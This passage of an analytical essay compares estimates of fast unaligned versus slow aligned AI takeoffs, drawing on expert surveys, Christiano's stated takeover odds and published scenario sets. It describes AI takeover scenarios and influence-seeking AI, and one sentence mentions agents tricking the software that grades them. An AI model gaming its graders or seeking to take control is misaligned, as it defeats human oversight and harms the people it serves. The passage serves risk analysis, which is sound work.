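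The survey that comes closest to comparing combinations is Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020, they sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause.

In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination", which is close to a fast, unaligned takeoff. Two other scenarios were the failures Christiano described in 2019, in which AI pursues easily measured goals or seeks influence. The remaining two were war and deliberate misuse. Researchers could also assign probability to scenarios that weren't on the list.

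The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the averages were between 15% and 18%. The median for other scenarios was 20%. As a group, the researchers therefore gave Christiano's two failure scenarios combined about twice as much probability as the sudden takeover. But they disagreed widely. For the sudden takeover, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher. The median researcher also rated their confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

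These results are better evidence about fast versus slow catastrophes than about fast, unaligned versus slow, aligned takeoffs. The researchers had to assume a catastrophe, so none of their answers covers a takeoff that goes well. The survey's descriptions of Christiano's failures also don't include how long they take, although people usually treat them as gradual.

The answers also don't show how dangerous a fast takeoff is. Suppose a third of the catastrophes caused by unaligned AI come from fast takeoffs and the rest from slow ones. If a fifth of takeoffs are fast, a fast takeoff is twice as likely as a slow one to end in such a catastrophe. If half of takeoffs are fast, a fast takeoff is half as likely as a slow one to do so.

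Of the researchers who replied, 69% had lowered their estimate for the sudden takeover since entering the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett warn that these researchers may have decided some other catastrophe would probably happen first, rather than come to doubt fast takeoff.

In November 2026, Christiano said on the podcast with Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. If only a superintelligence could take over that soon, then without a slowdown, more than 30% of the cases in which superintelligence arrived within the year would have to end in a takeover. Since AI was only beginning to do most AI research in late 2026, the cases that ended in a takeover would all be fast,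 unaligned takeoffs.

The 30% figure is only a rough lower bound for u in an exceptionally fast takeoff. An unaligned superintelligence might wait more than a year before taking control, and an AI might take control without being superintelligent. Christiano also thinks that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, which is compatible with a much higher u.

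In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month, Christiano said a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI developed as fast as possible. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots", and people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He gave no matching figure for a slow takeoff with aligned AI, so even his estimates cover only one side of the comparison.

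### Why these figures cannot simply be combined

The 2023 median of 5% for extinction or severe loss of power isn't a probability of unaligned AI given a takeoff. Some respondents may have chosen a low number because they doubted that AI would ever become powerful enough, and others because they expected people to recover from an unaligned AI. Treating the 5% as that probability would make the chance of aligned AI 95%. With the 2023 median of 10% for a fast takeoff, the formula would then put a slow, aligned takeoff ahead by 85 points.

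Survey results also depend on who responds. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they invited both philosophers and technical researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the more speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, compared with about 7% for those in ordinary technical research. People who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

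Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer was about 50%. AI researchers' median answer to nearly the same question was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the kind of people who attend such events, but also to changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress. Views can also differ by occupation among experts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies.

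Forecasts can also rest on different assumptions about policy. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they forecast very capable AI before 2028, but an overall probability has to allow for one. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 40%, then the overall chance of a fast takeoff is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%. That is below the pessimistic threshold of 44%, although 60% is well above it.

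Several recent estimates also share evidence. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited METR's findings about Anthropic as one reason he changed his view. The same findings were the biggest reason the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines. If METR overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, Christiano's estimate is probably too high and the AI Futures Project's timelines are probably too short, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

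A more basic objection is that nobody should give these probabilities. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, responds to Hubinger that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% like a weather forecast, which experts can check against thousands of past days. But people who avoid numbers still have to decide whether the risk justifies slowing down. Stating numbers at least lets them find contradictions in their views. For example, someone who gives a fast takeoff a 70% chance and aligned AI a 40% chance cannot consistently think that a slow, aligned takeoff is more likely than a fast, unaligned one.

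### Futures without a takeoff

All these comparisons assume that a takeoff happens, as do many well-known sets of scenarios. Other sets include a future in which progress stalls.

| Set of scenarios | What varies | Includes a future without takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| The two endings of *AI 2027* | Whether the leading company slows down | No |
| Clarke and Martin's seven takeover scenarios | How people lose control | No |
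| Altman's matrix | When takeoff starts and how long it lasts | No |
| The Centre for Future Generations' five futures | Speed of progress and concentration of development | Yes |

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures. In one, AI progress stalls. Others involve dominant companies, rivalry between countries or a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. Each future has two endings, so the same speed of progress can turn out well or badly. Özcan and colleagues say they are not predicting a single outcome, so the fact that progress stalls in one of the five futures doesn't mean it has a 20% chance of stalling.

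In the plateau scenario, companies run out of high-quality training data, and adding compute brings less and less improvement. AI agents remain unreliable on long tasks, businesses take years to adopt them, and investors lose interest. The scenario has two endings, neither of which includes superintelligence. In one, a huge training run in 2027 disappoints, and AI becomes a useful but fairly ordinary technology. In the other, the run succeeds well enough to revive excitement, and criminals use freely available models for a wave of cyberattacks.

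In the scenario, AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but METR found the opposite at Anthropic at that time, so the scenario's dates no longer fit. A plateau could still come later.

A plateau in AI progress is easy to confuse with a slow takeoff, but it isn't one under the definitions used here. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contrasts "fast" progress driven by automated research with "gradual" progress that reaches a plateau and leads to narrower systems. A takeoff that took ten years but ended in superintelligence doesn't clearly fit either category. A plateau doesn't imply alignment either, since in the plateau scenario AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks.

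Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a fast takeoff, 40% to a slow one and 20% to none. The pessimistic threshold of 44% applies only to futures with a takeoff, and in those the chance of a fast one is 50%, which is above the threshold. With the pessimistic figures, a fast, unaligned takeoff has a 30% chance and a slow, aligned one 24%. Wrongly counting the 20% without a takeoff as slow and aligned would raise that 24% to 44% and reverse the result.
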